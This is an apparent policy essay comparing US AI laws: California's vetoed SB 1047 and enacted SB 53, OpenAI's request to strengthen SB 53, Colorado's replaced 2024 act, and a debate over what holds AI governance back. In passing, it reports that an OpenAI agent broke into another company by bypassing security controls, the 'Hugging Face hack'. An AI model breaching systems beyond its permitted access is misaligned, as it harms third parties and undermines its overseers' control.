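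Private evaluators can make up for a lack of public staff. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (being sued for damages) when customers misuse their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants the bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. They would oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because a threshold based on today's best model soon covers ordinary ones.

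Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom but, like the FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme, needs officials who can recognise lax work. It also depends on how much developers fear being sued, because its incentive for joining is protection from suits over customers' actions. If courts seldom hold developers responsible for those actions, the protection is worth little and few will join. The protection is more valuable to developers when courts often do, but people harmed by misuse then lose a defendant who could have paid them.

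A sponsor with no prospect of a vote can keep a draft ready for a crisis. This takes little work, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were circulating a draft before the Hugging Face hack. But a stored draft goes out of date and may not address the harm involved in the crisis, and legislators in a hurry may pass it anyway. Someone has to revise the text every few months and decide in advance which clauses can be cut.

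### California's second attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it.

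Wiener had narrowed the bill before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, partly in response to Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The concessions softened Anthropic's position but did not win over Newsom, whose signature the bill needed.

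Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. He also convened a working group of experts, led by Li and two others, which published its final report in June 2025.

SB 53 began in 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and publicly owned computing power. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, drawing on the working group's "trust, but verify" approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The July version also required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, while trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet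 opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
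| Computing providers | Must identify large customers and be able to cut them off | No duties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations, where there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

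For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first harmful violation fell from $50 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. The lobbying surely mattered, but so did the veto, because Wiener had good reason not to send Newsom a bill with the same duties again.

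Newsom signed SB 53 even though it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and he had criticised regulation by model size. His published reason for the veto was therefore probably incomplete, and the old bill's duties and liability probably mattered at least as much. It also helped that Li, a prominent opponent of the old bill, had helped to write the recommendations behind the new one. A sponsor dealing with a reluctant governor can learn more by asking which provisions he would accept than by answering the objections in his veto message.

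On 22 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The monitoring requirement would cover conduct very like the hack, which SB 53's reporting rules had missed.

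*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. Engadget says OpenAI opposed it in 2024, but that year's bill was SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI did not name SB 53 in its August 2025 letter to Newsom. In that letter, OpenAI asked the state to harmonise its rules with federal and international ones and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation. Diario TI reasonably calls OpenAI's later request to strengthen SB 53 a change of emphasis, not the withdrawal of a documented formal objection.

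OpenAI also gave up fairly little by making the request. Four days earlier it had reported that it had improved containment, widened its monitoring and slowed some training. A law requiring much of this would demand little further change from OpenAI and would bind its competitors too. OpenAI did not ask for the return of mandatory audits or larger penalties. Its support still helps legislators, who can now quote a leading developer when others say that monitoring during training is impractical.

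### Did the narrower law achieve less?

SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 would have, and the difference mattered in 2026. Because SB 53 doesn't require audits, outsiders in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had to argue over OpenAI's own wording. When OpenAI's agent broke into another company, the Attorney General relied on older laws. Whether SB 1047 would have done better in that case is less clear. It required companies to report only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the hack didn't increase that risk.

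But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law at all. SB 53 also seems to have made later laws easier to pass. Ten months later, Illinois adopted a similar law and restored the annual audits that California had given up. The FRONTIER Act uses the same definition of catastrophic harm as SB 53. Legislators elsewhere could point to a law that was in force and had not driven AI companies out of California.

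New York's experience counts against this optimistic account, because a narrow law can limit states that would have gone further. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When legislators aligned the act with SB 53, they cut both maximums by 90 per cent.

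On balance, SB 53 enabled more than it prevented, mainly because of the Illinois audits. That judgement depends on the audits surviving. If Congress overrides them before 2028 without replacing them with something comparable, the narrower law will have achieved much less than its supporters hoped.

### Colorado passed its law first and fixed it later

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also had doubts about an AI bill, SB 24-205. He publicly asked legislators to revisit it, then signed it on 17 May 2024, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The law covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators repeatedly failed to agree on a revision and postponed the law to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein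 Sandler.

A working group that Polis convened in autumn 2025 finally produced a compromise, which the legislature adopted largely intact. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support from both parties. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the 2024 act would have started, so the earlier act never applied to anyone.

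Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the state's new law drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the compulsory risk management programme, the annual impact assessment and the requirement to report discrimination to the Attorney General. A company must now tell people when it uses a covered tool and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against them, explain the tool's part in it. People can correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a human with authority to overturn the decision. The act also makes an appropriation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), so at least some money came with the new duties.

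The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but nobody knows when the state can enforce it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Under a court order that the parties requested, the state Attorney General will not pursue violations of either law that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days to file that request once the state adopts its final rules, and the state had not adopted them by 26 October. If the state adopts them on 1 January, xAI takes the full 28 days and the court rules two months after the filing, the Attorney General will not pursue violations that occur before about mid-April.

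Colorado's legislators also left their hardest question to the rules. The act applies only when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If software ranks 200 job applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications, the ranking clearly affects the other 180. But if the manager reads all 200 and glances at the scores at the end, people could disagree about whether the scores materially influenced the decision.

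Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* criticized the first draft of the rules, from August, for leaving it unclear when a tool materially influences a decision. The October draft would presume that certain outputs materially influence a decision unless the company shows otherwise. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state to narrow that presumption and to allow at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

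This illustrates Matland's trade-off, since a phrase that both parties could vote for in May became the subject of a dispute between businesses and a regulator in October. The presumption is worth defending because it would stop companies from quietly deciding that the law does not cover them, which employers can do under New York City's hiring law. Crenshaw's request for certainty about timing is also reasonable. The Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but such a promise is not binding.

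California took 15 months to get from a veto to a law in force. Colorado will have taken more than 31 months from its first signature, and some of the compliance work that companies did for the 2024 act was wasted. Signing a law that the governor already wants to change looks like the worse method, but the approaching deadline helped supporters by pushing businesses to accept some regulation in exchange for escaping the original act. If Polis had vetoed that act in 2024, Colorado might have no such law today.

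### Are good proposals or political support scarcer?

AI policy researchers have argued since at least 2023 about which missing condition holds AI governance back. Some believed concrete proposals were the main thing missing. They expected public support to grow by itself as companies released more powerful systems, and thought politicians could not act on a demand such as "make companies pass safety tests" until someone had specified the tests. Their evidence was the surge of concern in 2023, which produced a call for a six-month pause that they considered badly flawed.

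Others replied that ideas such as licensing frontier models or monitoring computing power were already concrete enough to campaign for. They argued that legislators often pass general language and leave the details to an agency, and that a government that wanted to monitor computing power would work out how. They thought campaigners should first win support and build relationships with officials, who know more than AI researchers about drafting rules. Several people in the debate thought political support and concrete proposals were both scarce, and disagreed only about where extra effort would do more good.

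Events in Congress support the second group's view. By late 2026, members had several detailed bills and the broad public support that the first group had predicted, but too few of the people who could block a law were committed to passing one, and another bill would have done little to change that.

The first group has a stronger case in the states. Colorado had the votes to pass a law in 2024 but was then unwilling to apply it. California's governor rejected one proposal and later accepted a redesigned one, so better design can create political will. A detailed bill can also leave out the tests that the first group asked for, as the FRONTIER Act does for acceptable risk.

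Both groups paid too little attention to institutional support. New York City's hiring law contained a fairly specific audit requirement, but the city enforced it poorly. Washington most lacks commitment from people with a veto, while places that have already passed laws more often lack staff and workable methods. A researcher without political connections can probably contribute most by developing and testing those methods, because California, New York and Illinois can use them now and Congress would need them if it ever passed its own law.
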